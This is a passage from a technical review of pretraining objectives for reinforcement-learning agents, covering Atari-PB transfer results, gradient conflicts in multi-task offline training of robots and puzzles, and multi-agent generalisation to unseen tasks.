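| None | untrained, frozen | −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Images | MAE | 6 | 3 | 26 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Images | CURL | 7 | 9 | 35 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Videos | ATC | 14 | 16 | 54 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Videos | SiamMAE | 22 | 14 | 50 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Videos | R3M version | 22 | 16 | 48 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
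| Demonstrations | Next action | 21 | 23 | 44 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Demonstrations | Forward (SPR) | 27 | 16 | 40 | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| Demonstrations | Inverse | 26 | 22 | 53 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Trajectories | Decision Transformer | 28 | 21 | 42 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| Trajectories | CQL-M | 33 | 20 | 39 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| Trajectories | CQL-D | 32 | 19 | 49 | 19 | 16 | 6 |

Donghu Kim and colleagues conclude that "task-agnostic" features, such as objects and their movement, help however much a game differs from the training games. They say knowledge of the player's character or of the reward helps in similar games but becomes less useful as the task changes.

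When agents copied experts on the familiar games, the three objectives that used rewards did best, followed on average by those that used actions, then videos, then images. Objectives that used rewards also did best in a separate test on changed versions of 21 of these games.

On the far games the order partly reverses. Video objectives averaged 51, demonstrations 46, trajectories 43 and images 31. But videos lead trajectories by only about 7 points, less than the 10-point difference between the two versions of CQL. Image objectives had the lowest average at every distance and with both ways of fine-tuning. They clearly beat an untrained frozen network, but these scores are no reason to prefer them to objectives that use rewards, even in unfamiliar games.

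On the near games, all three reward-based objectives scored 19 to 21 when copying experts, compared with 14 to 16 for the video-based objectives. Knowledge of actions and rewards thus carried over to new games of a familiar genre. This contradicts the paper's text, which places the reward-based objectives behind the video-based ones on these games.

A game's distance from the pretraining games matters much less when agents learn it by practice instead of copying. Agents pretrained on videos, demonstrations or trajectories averaged between 13 and 15 on the near games and between 9 and 11 on the far ones. Almost all the evidence for using videos to prepare agents for unfamiliar games comes from the copying test.

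### The odd position of inverse prediction

Inverse dynamics prediction doesn't fit the division into task-agnostic and task-specific knowledge. On the far games, it nearly tied with ATC when agents learned by copying experts, and did best when they learned by practice. On the near games, it beat every video objective when agents copied experts. The paper classifies it as task-specific because it needs actions, and averages its results with those of next-action and forward prediction, which hides how well it did.

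The inverse model may do well because it has to find whatever on the screen responds to the joystick, which is useful to know in almost any game. It also uses no rewards, so it is as self-supervised as ATC by the definition used here. Reward-free methods produced both the two best and the two worst results on the far games.

The paper supports its explanation with maps of the parts of the screen that each network responds to most. In *Space Invaders* and *Assault*, the networks that had learned from actions or rewards focused on the player's ship, while ATC's did not. The paper argues that such knowledge is useless in *Surround*, but CQL-D (−9.02) and ATC (−9.05) scored practically the same there, and inverse prediction did best (−8.76).

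### Five games, of which three count

The far group is small, and two of its games show little difference between the objectives in the copying test. In *Othello*, even the untrained frozen network scored higher than the reference agent. In *Klax*, the best network scored only 67 points, compared with the reference agent's 2,125. Because the interquartile mean excludes the highest and lowest scores, the far score depends mostly on *Basic Math*, *Human Cannonball* and *Surround*.

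ATC ranks first because of *Human Cannonball*, where it scored 2.8 and no other objective scored more than 1.8. Its average on *Basic Math* and *Surround* alone is 61, below inverse prediction (78), SiamMAE (74), the R3M version (71) and CQL-D (69). The four families keep the same order on these two games, with averages of 68 for videos, 65 for demonstrations, 61 for trajectories and 42 for images. So the finding doesn't depend on a single game, but the differences are small for a test with three seeds.

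Most objectives were also trained for up to 100 passes through the data, but forward prediction was trained for 25 and the Decision Transformer for 12. The researchers tuned the settings, and some objectives may need fewer passes, but the unequal training makes a low score for any one objective harder to interpret.

### More data and better players

The researchers repeated the copying test with a tenth of the data and with ten times as much, using one objective from each family. On the far games, the scores were:

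| Recorded steps | CURL (images) | ATC (videos) | Next action (demonstrations) | CQL-D (trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25 | 58 | 43 | 38 |
| 10 million | 35 | 54 | 44 | 49 |
| 100 million | 45 | 51 | 38 | 50 |

When the pretraining data grew from 10 to 100 million steps, ATC's lead over CQL-D, the reward-based objective, fell from 20 points to less than 1 on the most unfamiliar games. On the familiar games, CQL-D rose from 18 to 39 and ATC only from 13 to 16. These results are the most serious limit on the paper's main finding, because anyone who pretrains a large model will have more than 10 million steps. More data didn't help CQL-D everywhere, though, and its score on the near games fell from 19 to 16.

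The researchers also varied the skill of the recorded agents. Data from the ninth and tenth checkpoints ("expert") helped next-action prediction and CQL-D on the familiar games. On the far games, all four objectives did best with the mixture of all ten checkpoints. CQL-D scored 49 with the mixture and 38 with expert data. The researchers favour the explanation that good players repeat the same few patterns, so their recordings show less of each game. The label "expert" overstates the agents' skill, since *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* used the same first fifth of DQN training as its example of highly suboptimal data.

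### A smaller network, and no pretraining at all

All four objectives did better on the far games and worse on the near ones with a ResNet-18, which has fewer and narrower layers, than with the ResNet-50. ATC again scored highest on the far games, with 61, but CQL-D came second with 53. The ranking of videos over rewards therefore holds for two networks of the same type, though whether it holds for transformers is an open question.

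The researchers also trained the whole ResNet-18 from random weights on the expert play, which gave the frozen encoders a harder baseline to beat. This network scored 25 on the familiar games, while the four frozen encoders scored between 7 and 18, even though they had pretrained on those games. On the near games, training from scratch scored 16, about level with the best frozen encoder. With the ResNet-50, the paper reports that frozen video encoders slightly outperformed training from scratch. The researchers expect a larger advantage if the encoder is also fine-tuned, but they did not test this.

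Atari-PB also can't show whether variety in the training data helps, because it pretrained every encoder on all 50 games and none on the target game alone.

### When games share a goal

Other studies also found that learning from rewards carries over to new tasks with a familiar goal. *Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations* (Lekkala, Bao and colleagues, 2023) builds this idea into a contrastive loss that needs rewards but not actions. The method calculates $G$, the discounted return from each recorded frame onward, and trains the encoder to give similar codes to frames with similar values of $G$, including frames from different games. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a shot will hit an enemy in two steps for a reward of 1, the frame has $G = 0.81$ whatever the enemy looks like.

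One study pretrained an encoder on *Demon Attack* and *Space Invaders*, froze it, and used it to train agents on other shooting games. In the best case, these agents earned twice as much reward as agents with rival encoders, including a time-contrastive one. The test games correspond to Atari-PB's near group because, like the pretraining games, they are about shooting enemies.

The same distinction explains most of the conflict with *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, where pretraining with rewards did 82% better on average than other methods on five new games. In Atari-PB, two of those games, *Alien* and *Pong*, count as near, and the other three are training games. None resembles *Othello* or *Klax*. In addition, one of the methods that pretraining with rewards beat was a masked autoencoder trained on single observations, and that kind of objective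 also did badly in Atari-PB.

*Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* found much the same ranking of objectives for familiar tasks on simulated robot arms. Agents trained with PPO reached an average success rate of 86.4% with a random encoder, about 90% with a time-contrastive or general image encoder, 94.0% with an imitation encoder and 95.7% with one pretrained by offline reinforcement learning. The paper's own reward-based method reached 96.8%.

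That method corrects a weakness of learning from rewards. In recordings of successful attempts, the robot's joint positions indicate how far the task has progressed, so a network can predict future reward from them while nearly ignoring the camera. The method adds a loss that trains the network to rank good actions above others, which requires locating the object in the camera images. With a second algorithm, EXPO, the method raised success on 15 tasks from 79.1% to 90.5%, while ordinary offline reinforcement learning reached 83.7%. Each encoder was trained on its own target task, so these results don't test transfer between tasks.

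### Videos, photographs and actions at a larger scale

The advantage of videos over images has support outside Atari. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) tested how well large published encoders predict actions after tuning with an inverse dynamics loss. It measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Two encoders pretrained on video, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, reached 0.84 and 0.75, while Web-DINO, pretrained on images, reached 0.16. However, the encoders differ in both pretraining data and objectives, and accurate action prediction doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose good actions.

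The source of the pretraining images also matters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) reports that agents with encoders pretrained on photographs tend to overlook their opponent in the Atari game *Boxing*, and that an encoder with random initial weights adapted better. In Atari-PB, CURL learned from Atari screens, and the CURL agent scored 55 in *Boxing* after copying experts, compared with 10 for the untrained frozen network.

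*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports more negative results for general-purpose visual encoders, which it tested in agents that learn a model of their environment. In unfamiliar conditions, only one encoder did well in both sets of environments, and in the DeepMind Control Suite the pretrained encoders did worse than encoders trained from scratch. Pretraining on a large and varied set of images evidently does not guarantee transfer.

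*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this result alongside Atari-PB's. It summarises the Atari-PB result by saying that reward-specific pretraining "performs poorly in different target environments". This summary is too strong, since CQL-D came within 5 points of the best objective on the far games.

Learning to predict actions may also transfer better when the training games are more varied than Atari's. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, with the players' actions extracted automatically. In unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. The published summary does not group the new games by how much they differ from the training games, and with so many training games, few new ones will be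 as unfamiliar as *Othello* is to an agent trained on shooting games.

It's also possible to combine the objectives. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, trained one transformer on 15 Atari games to predict the next image, the reward and the end of the episode, and to estimate the value of each action with CQL. The total loss is

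$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{world}} + L_{\text{action}}.$$

They argue that the prediction loss keeps Q-learning stable in a large network. After fine-tuning on 5,000 steps (about four episodes) from each of five new games, the model scored 65% on the DQN scale, 70% better than competing models on average. Part of that gain may come from planning, because the model also uses its predictions to look several steps ahead before it acts.

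## When tasks pull the weights in opposite directions: offline training on many robots

One suspected cause of the negative transfer in the Atari experiments is that updates for different games change the same weights in opposite directions. In 2026, researchers checked for this conflict in walking robots, robot arms and puzzle-solving agents by comparing the gradients of the tasks' losses. In the most detailed of these studies, they trained the policies with rewards, so the results apply only partly to self-supervised pretraining.

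### The arithmetic of a conflict

The gradient of a loss tells how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Suppose that a network has two weights and trains on two tasks, whose gradients are

$$g_1 = (3,\ 1), \qquad g_2 = (-1,\ 0.5).$$

Lowering the second weight helps both tasks, but lowering the first helps task 1 and hurts task 2. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

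$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert} = \frac{-2.5}{3.16 \times 1.12} \approx -0.71$$

Joint training adds the gradients, which gives $(2,\ 1.5)$, and moves the weights by $-s\,(2,\ 1.5)$ for some small step size $s$. The losses then change by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 = -s\,(3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1.5) = -7.5s, \qquad \Delta L_2 = -s\,(-1 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot 1.5) = +1.25s.$$

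The total loss falls by $6.25s$, so training seems to be going well while task 2 gets worse.

The damage depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. If the second gradient were three times as long, at $(-3,\ 1.5)$, the cosine would still be −0.71, but a step along the sum would lower both losses, by $2.5s$ and $3.75s$. A small step along the sum of two equally long gradients never raises either loss. The task that is harmed is the one with the much smaller gradient, and the cosine can't identify it because it doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths.

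Unlike the ambiguity in the two corridors, this conflict can arise even when the network can tell the tasks apart and some set of weights would work well for all of them.

### One policy for sixteen robots

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy to make 16 simulated robots walk. Nine have four legs, six have two and one has six. The reward has the same terms for every robot, such as keeping to the commanded speed and avoiding collisions, but the weights on those terms differ between robots.

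Because the robots also differ in their number of joints, the network encodes each joint's readings together with a description of that joint, then pools the results into a vector of fixed size. It uses each joint's description again to produce that joint's action. The descriptions also give the policy information about the kind of body it controls.

Each robot has six data sets of 1 million recorded steps each, three for walking forwards and three for walking backwards. The expert sets come from a fully trained agent. The expert replay sets contain steps sampled evenly from the agent's training, up to the point where it walks well. In the 70% suboptimal sets, 700,000 steps come from early in training and 300,000 from late.

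Abe and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL uses the rewards to estimate $V(s)$, the value of a state, and $Q(s,a)$, the value of an action in that state. It then copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right], \qquad w(s,a) = \exp\left(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\right)$$

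With every weight $w$ set to 1, this is behavioural cloning. IQL and behavioural cloning did equally well on expert data. Of the four data sets with mixed play, IQL did better on three and cloning on the fourth.

### Who gains and who loses

To measure transfer, the researchers trained a separate policy on each robot's recordings and compared its return with that of the joint policy. On the expert data for walking forwards, the average returns were nearly the same, at 63.3 and 63.4. On the 70% suboptimal data, some robots did far better with joint training and others did far worse. The table includes every robot whose return with IQL changed by more than 10 points, plus one other robot.

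| Robot | Legs | IQL: alone | IQL: joint | TD3+BC: alone | TD3+BC: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.5 | 40.1 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Badger | 4 | 16.0 | 40.5 | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| Unitree A1 | 4 | 14.6 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 33.4 | 1.4 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 | 66.7 | 1.9 |
| Talos | 2 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 74.0 | 6.1 |
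| Average of all 16 | | 39.4 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 35.6 |

With IQL, the average fell by less than 2 points because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Abe and colleagues attribute the gains to transfer among the four-legged robots, which provide most of the data. They attribute the losses on H1 and G1 to a lack of similar robots.

The TD3+BC results in the paper's appendix weaken the case for positive transfer. TD3+BC learned to walk with Go1, Go2 and Badger from each robot's own recordings. With joint training, no robot gained as much as one point, and six lost more than 10. So the gains with IQL seem to reflect that algorithm's failure on single robots more than a general benefit of shared data. The collapse of H1 and G1, however, occurs with both algorithms.

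### Poor data and varied bodies

Abe and colleagues then computed each robot's policy gradient during training and counted the pairs of robots whose gradients had a negative cosine. The share of negative pairs rose as the proportion of suboptimal data increased from 0% to 30% to 70%. With 70% suboptimal data, it also rose as they added robots, from three similar Unitree robots to all nine four-legged robots to all 16 robots. Both trends also appeared with TD3+BC. But each robot's average cosine with the others stayed positive, between 0.07 and 0.13 for IQL.

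Robots with similar bodies tend to produce similar gradients. The researchers described each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, and measured the distance between each pair of graphs. Similarity by this measure correlated with gradient alignment at 0.63 for IQL and 0.71 for TD3+BC.

The link between conflict and lost performance is less certain. Abe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.815 between a robot's transfer and its average cosine, and conclude that conflicts underlie negative transfer. But they included only the six robots whose return changed by more than 10 points. Across all 16 robots, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.28. ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, had the least aligned gradients but lost almost no performance with IQL.

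### Updating similar robots together

A stronger test is whether reducing the conflict improves the policy. Before training, Abe and colleagues used the distances between bodies to sort the robots into a fixed number of groups. Each training step updates the value estimates using data from all robots at once, then updates the policy on one group after another, in random order.

On the 70% suboptimal data for walking forwards, grouping raised IQL's average return from 36.6 to 51.2 (39.8%). The average gain over both directions was 34%. Grouping made almost no difference on expert data, where joint training had not hurt performance.

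Part of the gain comes from extra training, because four groups mean four policy updates per batch instead of one. With equally many updates on smaller batches, ordinary IQL's return rose from 37.6 to 44.2, compared with 52.0 for grouping. The number of updates therefore explains close to half of the gain, but not the remaining 7.8 points.

The choice of groups matters. Random groups reached only 38.7. Groups that a person might choose, mainly by number of legs, reached 34.5, slightly less than no grouping. The researchers suggest that leg count misses details such as motor placement and weight distribution.

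It's less clear how grouping works, because all the groups still change the same weights. Two small steps taken in turn amount to roughly one step along the sum of the gradients, so taking turns can't remove a conflict by itself. Grouping may help by making the gradients more equal in length. Training caps every gradient at a length of 0.5, and with grouping the cap applies to each group separately. Shortening both gradients in the earlier example to 0.5 gives a step that lowers both losses, by about $0.46s$ and $0.16s$. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which also can't account for why random groups failed.

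### A bad joint policy can still be good pretraining

In another test, Abe and colleagues pretrained the network on 15 robots and then trained it on the sixteenth. They report results for Badger, Cassie (a two-legged robot) and G1, which had lost nearly all its return in joint training. All three learned markedly faster than without the pretraining.

The description of this test doesn't name the data set, so the recordings may have been better than the ones on which G1 collapsed. The comparison is also with no pretraining, rather than with pretraining on the same robot. Still, the result suggests that a network that fails to control a body during joint training can nevertheless learn something useful for it, which shows once the weights no longer have to suit the other robots too. Scores from joint training may therefore underestimate how useful a network is as a starting point.

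### Would losses without rewards conflict too?

The arithmetic applies to any losses that share weights. The same study also has some direct evidence that next-action prediction seems to suffer from conflicts between bodies. Grouping improved behavior cloning, which uses no rewards, by 26% on average on the two suboptimal data sets, though without a correction for the extra updates.

The study didn't measure whether the link with body shape holds for forward and inverse dynamics prediction, but it probably does, since the same motor command moves a four-legged robot and a humanoid quite differently.

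Poor data is less likely to have the same effect on every loss. IQL must estimate which recorded actions were good, and that becomes harder when most of them weren't. Next-action prediction has a related difficulty, because early and late versions of the same agent act differently in the same state. Forward prediction doesn't depend on the behaviour policy if the observation reveals the full state, so poor recordings need not add conflict. SMART's good results with random recordings are consistent with this, although its mixture was much smaller, with only four bodies.

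Tasks can still conflict when training leaves out rewards, however. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning language models on several tasks, and derives that gradients interfere significantly more when a model imitates fixed target answers than when it learns from rewards for answers it generates itself. Self-supervised losses also have fixed targets, as does IQL's policy loss, which copies recorded actions. IQL's fixed targets may be one reason Abe and colleagues found so much conflict despite using rewards.

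### Sixty-five kitchen tasks

*MorphAct* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measured conflict between tasks in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that learns from expert demonstrations. It has a vision-language module that processes camera images and instructions, and a smaller action module that produces the robot's movements. The researchers took a version already trained on simulated kitchen work and computed its gradients on 65 tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap.

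As a control, they also compared gradients from different episodes of the same task. The table gives the share of comparisons with a negative cosine similarity.

| Module | Different tasks | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | 47.80% | 38.94% |
| Action | 48.28% | 42.69% |

The control shows how much gradients conflict even when the task stays the same. Two unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time, so 47.80% is close to chance. Gradients from different tasks are nearly unrelated rather than opposed, with an average cosine of 0.001 in the vision-language module and 0.003 in the action module. Gradients from episodes of the same task are slightly more aligned, with averages of 0.010 and 0.025 respectively.

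Liu and colleagues also took single training steps on one task and measured the effect on the others. Each step lowered the loss on its own batch but raised it on 22 to 46 of the other 64 tasks. Across all steps, the loss on other tasks rose 8,310 times and fell 8,326 times. On fresh episodes of the same task, it rose in 133 of 260 cases. With batches of 16 samples, a single step mostly fits the batch, so these counts are weak evidence about whether the tasks themselves conflict.

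The timing of the measurement may matter too. Once joint training reaches a minimum of the total loss, the tasks' gradients add up to zero, so some must point against others, however closely they aligned earlier. Abe and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking the gradients throughout training.

### The same puzzles as text and as images

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the largest difference between two kinds of input in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which accepts both text and images, on six kinds of puzzle, including a small sudoku, counting rectangles and rotating a grid of numbers. Each puzzle had two versions with the same rules, one showing its state as text and the other as an image. The model learned from rewards for correct answers.

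For each version, the researchers compared six models trained on one puzzle each with a single model trained on all six. With text, average accuracy fell from 70.4% for the separate models to 69.5% for the single model, a relative drop of 1.3%. With images, it fell from 48.4% to 43.2%, a relative drop of 10.7%. Gradients between puzzles were also more extreme with images, and some pairs were strongly opposed.

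The rules are identical in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. Every model trained on the same total number of samples, so the joint model had only a sixth as many per puzzle in both versions. But learning to read an image may take more samples, in which case some of the loss comes from too little training rather than from conflict between puzzles. Sudoku, which fell from 72.9% to 59.1%, accounts for almost half of the drop with images. Without it, the relative drop would be about 8%.

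For some pairs of image puzzles, training on either one greatly improved accuracy on the other. Training only on rotating grids raised accuracy at reading them in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on spirals did. Both puzzles require the model to read numbers off a grid, which is evidently the hard part.

The result matters for shared visual encoders because it traces much of the harm from mixing to perception. It fits the contrast between Stooke and colleagues' simulated bodies, which look alike, and their Atari games, which don't. But Zhu and colleagues trained with rewards, and a network trained with a self-supervised loss might learn to process images with less interference.

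### Correcting gradients and choosing partners

Researchers have tried four main remedies, which differ in how much information they require about each task. The most direct is to correct the gradients. PCGrad checks each pair of gradients and, if their cosine is negative, removes from each the part that points against the other. In the earlier example, $g_1$ becomes $(1,\ 2)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(-0.25,\ 0.75)$. A step along their sum lowers both losses, but task 1's loss falls by $5s$ instead of the $7.5s$ it would fall without the correction. Task 2's loss falls by $0.625s$.

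Gradient correction needs no rewards, but it requires a task label for each recording and computes a separate gradient for each task. *CRLoMTL* (2026) notes that such methods often add considerable computation. On the robots' two suboptimal data sets, PCGrad improved IQL by only 7% on average. A method that regroups tasks during training, based on how updates for one task affect another, improved it by 18%, and Abe and colleagues' fixed groups improved it by 34%.

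Forming the fixed groups requires a description of each robot's body, which robot builders always have. Calculating the distances between all 16 robots took less than a second. The method has no obvious counterpart for Atari games, which have no such description.

Zhu and colleagues instead selected 30 environments to train on together from a pool of 200. They preferred environments that require new abilities, have little in common with those already selected, and have gradients that don't oppose the gradients of those earlier choices. This method takes much more preparation because a strong language model first has to label the abilities in recorded attempts at every environment.

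The selection raised success in unseen environments by 40% over the untrained model. Without the penalty for opposed gradients, the gain was 2.8%. Both figures are averages over two kinds of environment. The penalty mattered mostly in environments that require several moves, where the score was 12.2 with it and 6.8 without it, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model. In environments that require a single answer, success was 21.0% with the penalty and 18.5% without it.

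### Prompts and separate weights

Other remedies identify the task for the network, or give each task some weights of its own, without changing the gradients. *DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the 50 robot-arm tasks of Meta-World. All of them are versions of the Decision Transformer and use rewards. The scores are success rates for two grades of recordings.

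| Method | What separates the tasks | Better recordings | Poorer recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDT | a task label | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Prompt-DT | a recorded segment as a prompt | 71.6% | 51.4% |
| HarmoDT, random masks | a prompt and a random subset of weights | 74.2% | 52.5% |
| HarmoDT, best version | a prompt and the weights that matter most to the task | 78.8% | 57.5% |
| DaCe-DT | a prompt chosen anew at each step | 88.4% | 64.0% |

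As in Gato, the prompt is a stretch of recorded behaviour placed before the agent's own history. Unlike a label, it also works for a new task if someone has recorded an example.

HarmoDT adds a mask for each task that switches off some of the shared weights. Even random masks helped a little, perhaps because they reduce the overlap between tasks. Masks that keep the weights with the largest gradients on a task worked better. *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces these all-or-nothing masks with gradual ones and adjusts them during training. Masks require a task label for every recording, and a new task has no mask at first.

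DaCe-DT changes the prompt instead. It learns a suitable prompt length for each task. In a test with fixed lengths, 5 steps were enough for reaching a target, but pushing a coffee mug worked best with 30. It also searches the recordings for a successful segment that resembles the current situation, and it corrects unrealistic target returns. On 30 tasks, each of the three changes alone raised the success rate from 71% to between 83% and 85%, and together they raised it to 93%.

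These gains have more than one cause, and the correction of returns has little to do with conflicts between tasks. The method also needs task labels, rewards to identify successful segments, and a few expert segments for each unseen task. Prompt length and search by similarity could in principle work without rewards, but then the method couldn't separate good segments from bad ones.

Several losses on the same task can also conflict, which is a risk for any pretraining that combines objectives. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model with six objectives, including predicting the next state, filling in the middle of a trajectory and generating a trajectory backwards from its end. Each objective has its own small set of added weights, and all six share another set, while the original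 weights stay frozen. The model then generates extra training data and becomes the policy.

On 30 Meta-World tasks with suboptimal data, this method succeeded 69.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for HarmoDT. With a tenth of the data, the rates were 51.8% and 42.6%. Removing the shared weights lowered the full-data result to 63.1%, so sharing some weights across objectives evidently helped. The main ablations don't include a version in which all six objectives train one common set of weights, so they don't measure how much the separation helps. The method also needs a written description of each task that states the goal and the recorded agent's skill.

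### Weights that change with the situation

MorphAct does not use task labels. Each time the robot plans its next few movements, two additional networks take the current images, instruction and robot state as input and generate small changes to the weights of the vision-language and action modules. The weights can therefore change within a single task, for example between reaching for a cup and setting it down.

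Liu and colleagues added this to three existing robot models. Average success rose by 8 to 16 percentage points on Meta-World and by 8 to 14 points on four tasks with real robots, with 50 attempts per real-robot task. The additional networks also add weights and computation, so the gains may not come from less conflict between tasks.

A further test used LIBERO, the robot-arm benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had tested Premier-TACO, to compare ways of choosing the weight changes. Changes that depended on the current situation gave a success rate of 97.2%. Changes that depended only on the task's label gave 88.3%, below the original model's 93.1%, so the label alone was not enough, at least in this design. Generating the weights also made the robot's planning about a fifth slower on two of the models.

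## One task or many in the training data: a multi-agent comparison from 2026

Adding tasks to the training data can make a model worse at the tasks already in the data, especially when the recordings are poor, but it may still make the model better at tasks that are not in the data. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training models on one to ten tasks and running them on tasks left out of the data. Because two of their three methods learn from rewards and the models are not fine-tuned on the new tasks, the study is about variety in the recordings rather than self-supervised pretraining.

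### Four games for teams

The agents in these tasks work in teams and share one reward. There are four environments:

- **Robot warehouse.** Robots fetch requested goods and deliver them to workstations. The team earns +1 per delivery and nothing else. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and a collision ends the episode.
- **Connector.** Each agent draws a path across a grid to its own target. The paths are permanent and impassable, so an agent can block its teammates.
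- **Level-based foraging.** Agents of different strengths collect food, and some items need several agents at once.
- **SMAX.** A team of marines fights another team that a fixed program controls, in a simplified version of StarCraft.

Each environment is one domain, and its tasks differ in layout, size or number of agents. No model trains on two environments.

Most of the test tasks are bigger than anything in training. The warehouse recordings have two, four or eight robots, while the test tasks have 16 or 32. In Connector, the largest training task has 13 agents on a 39 × 39 grid, and the largest test task has 45 agents on a 72 × 72 grid. The change in SMAX is smaller, since the test battle of five against five falls between the training battles of three against three and six against six. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) notes that offline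 methods often fail with unseen combinations of agents, so changing the number of agents is a demanding test.

### The model and its training signal

Eight robots with five actions each have 390,625 possible joint actions. To avoid choosing among all of them, the network picks one agent's action at a time, given the actions already picked:

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi\left(a^{i_k} \mid \tau,\, a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{k-1}}\right)$$

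Here $\tau$ is the history of observations and actions, and $i_1, \dots, i_n$ is an ordering of the $n$ agents. For tasks with fewer agents, the researchers fill the empty places with zeros and leave them out of the loss. The network gets no task label, so it has to infer the task from what the agents observe and how many there are.

The three methods use this same network but train it with different losses. The first uses the loss from *Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025), a form of Q-learning adapted to choosing actions in sequence. The second uses CQL, and the third uses behavioural cloning. Only the first two need rewards.

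The recordings are samples of play taken throughout training, as agents learned each task by practice. They therefore mix poor and expert play, though the foraging and Connector recordings are mostly expert because the agents learned those tasks quickly. Cloning needs no rewards here, but the agents it copies learned from rewards.

Models trained on more tasks also have more training data. Each task adds its own recordings, about 4 million steps in foraging, 10 million in Connector and 50 million in SMAX, so a model trained on all ten Connector tasks has ten times the data of a model trained on one. SMART's comparison with single-task pretraining probably had the same problem. Every model does get the same amount of training, 60,000 updates on batches of 480 short excerpts divided evenly among its tasks.

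### Scores on unseen tasks

The table gives the average score on the test tasks after training on all available tasks. A score of 100% equals the score of an agent that practised on the test task itself. The last column compares multi-task with single-task training, averaged over the three methods.

| Environment | Training tasks | Test tasks | Oryx | CQL | Cloning | Gain over one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
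| Warehouse | 8 | 12 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 5.4 times |
| Connector | 10 | 11 | 85% | 67% | 78% | 2.9 times |
| SMAX | 5 | 7 | 73% | 89% | 88% | 3.2 times |
| Foraging | 5 | 4 | 80% | 56% | 80% | 1.3 times |

Hidaoui and colleagues plot the single-task scores but don't give the numbers. Dividing the average multi-task score by the gain suggests single-task scores of roughly 10% in the warehouse, 26% in Connector, 26% in SMAX and 55% in foraging. These are only estimates, partly because each published gain is the largest found at any number of tasks. Still, they show that the warehouse's 5.4-fold gain is in large part because its single-task score was very low, and that SMAX probably gained more in percentage points.

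Scores on the test tasks mostly rose as the researchers added training tasks, then levelled off. CQL got worse in foraging, and the researchers suspect that its training data had too little variety in skill.

In the warehouse, adding tasks lowered scores on the training tasks but raised them on the test tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the decline to limited network capacity. Each task also got less training because the number of updates was fixed.

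They also conclude that offline reinforcement learning generalises better than cloning. Its advantage is clear in the warehouse, where rewards are rare and the recordings vary most in skill. In foraging and SMAX, the better of the two reward-based methods led cloning by a point or less, and neither beat cloning in all four environments. So the models can benefit from training on several tasks without using rewards in their loss, although rewards sometimes help.

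### More steps or more tasks?

Hidaoui and colleagues made three sizes of the warehouse data to separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data. Across all eight tasks, the smallest has 48 million steps and the largest 246 million. With the number of tasks fixed, more steps improved scores on the training tasks, but scores on new tasks levelled off. The gains from adding tasks therefore probably didn't come from the extra data that came with them.

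This evidence is fairly good, but it's indirect and comes from one environment. A direct test would keep the total number of steps fixed and divide it among more or fewer tasks. The recordings are large enough for such a test. In the largest collection, the smallest warehouse with two robots has 37 million steps, about as many as six typical tasks combined in the smallest collection.

Training only on the last third of each agent's practice, which had the better recordings, raised scores on the warehouse training tasks but barely changed scores on the new test tasks. Training only on the first two thirds gave the worst results on both.

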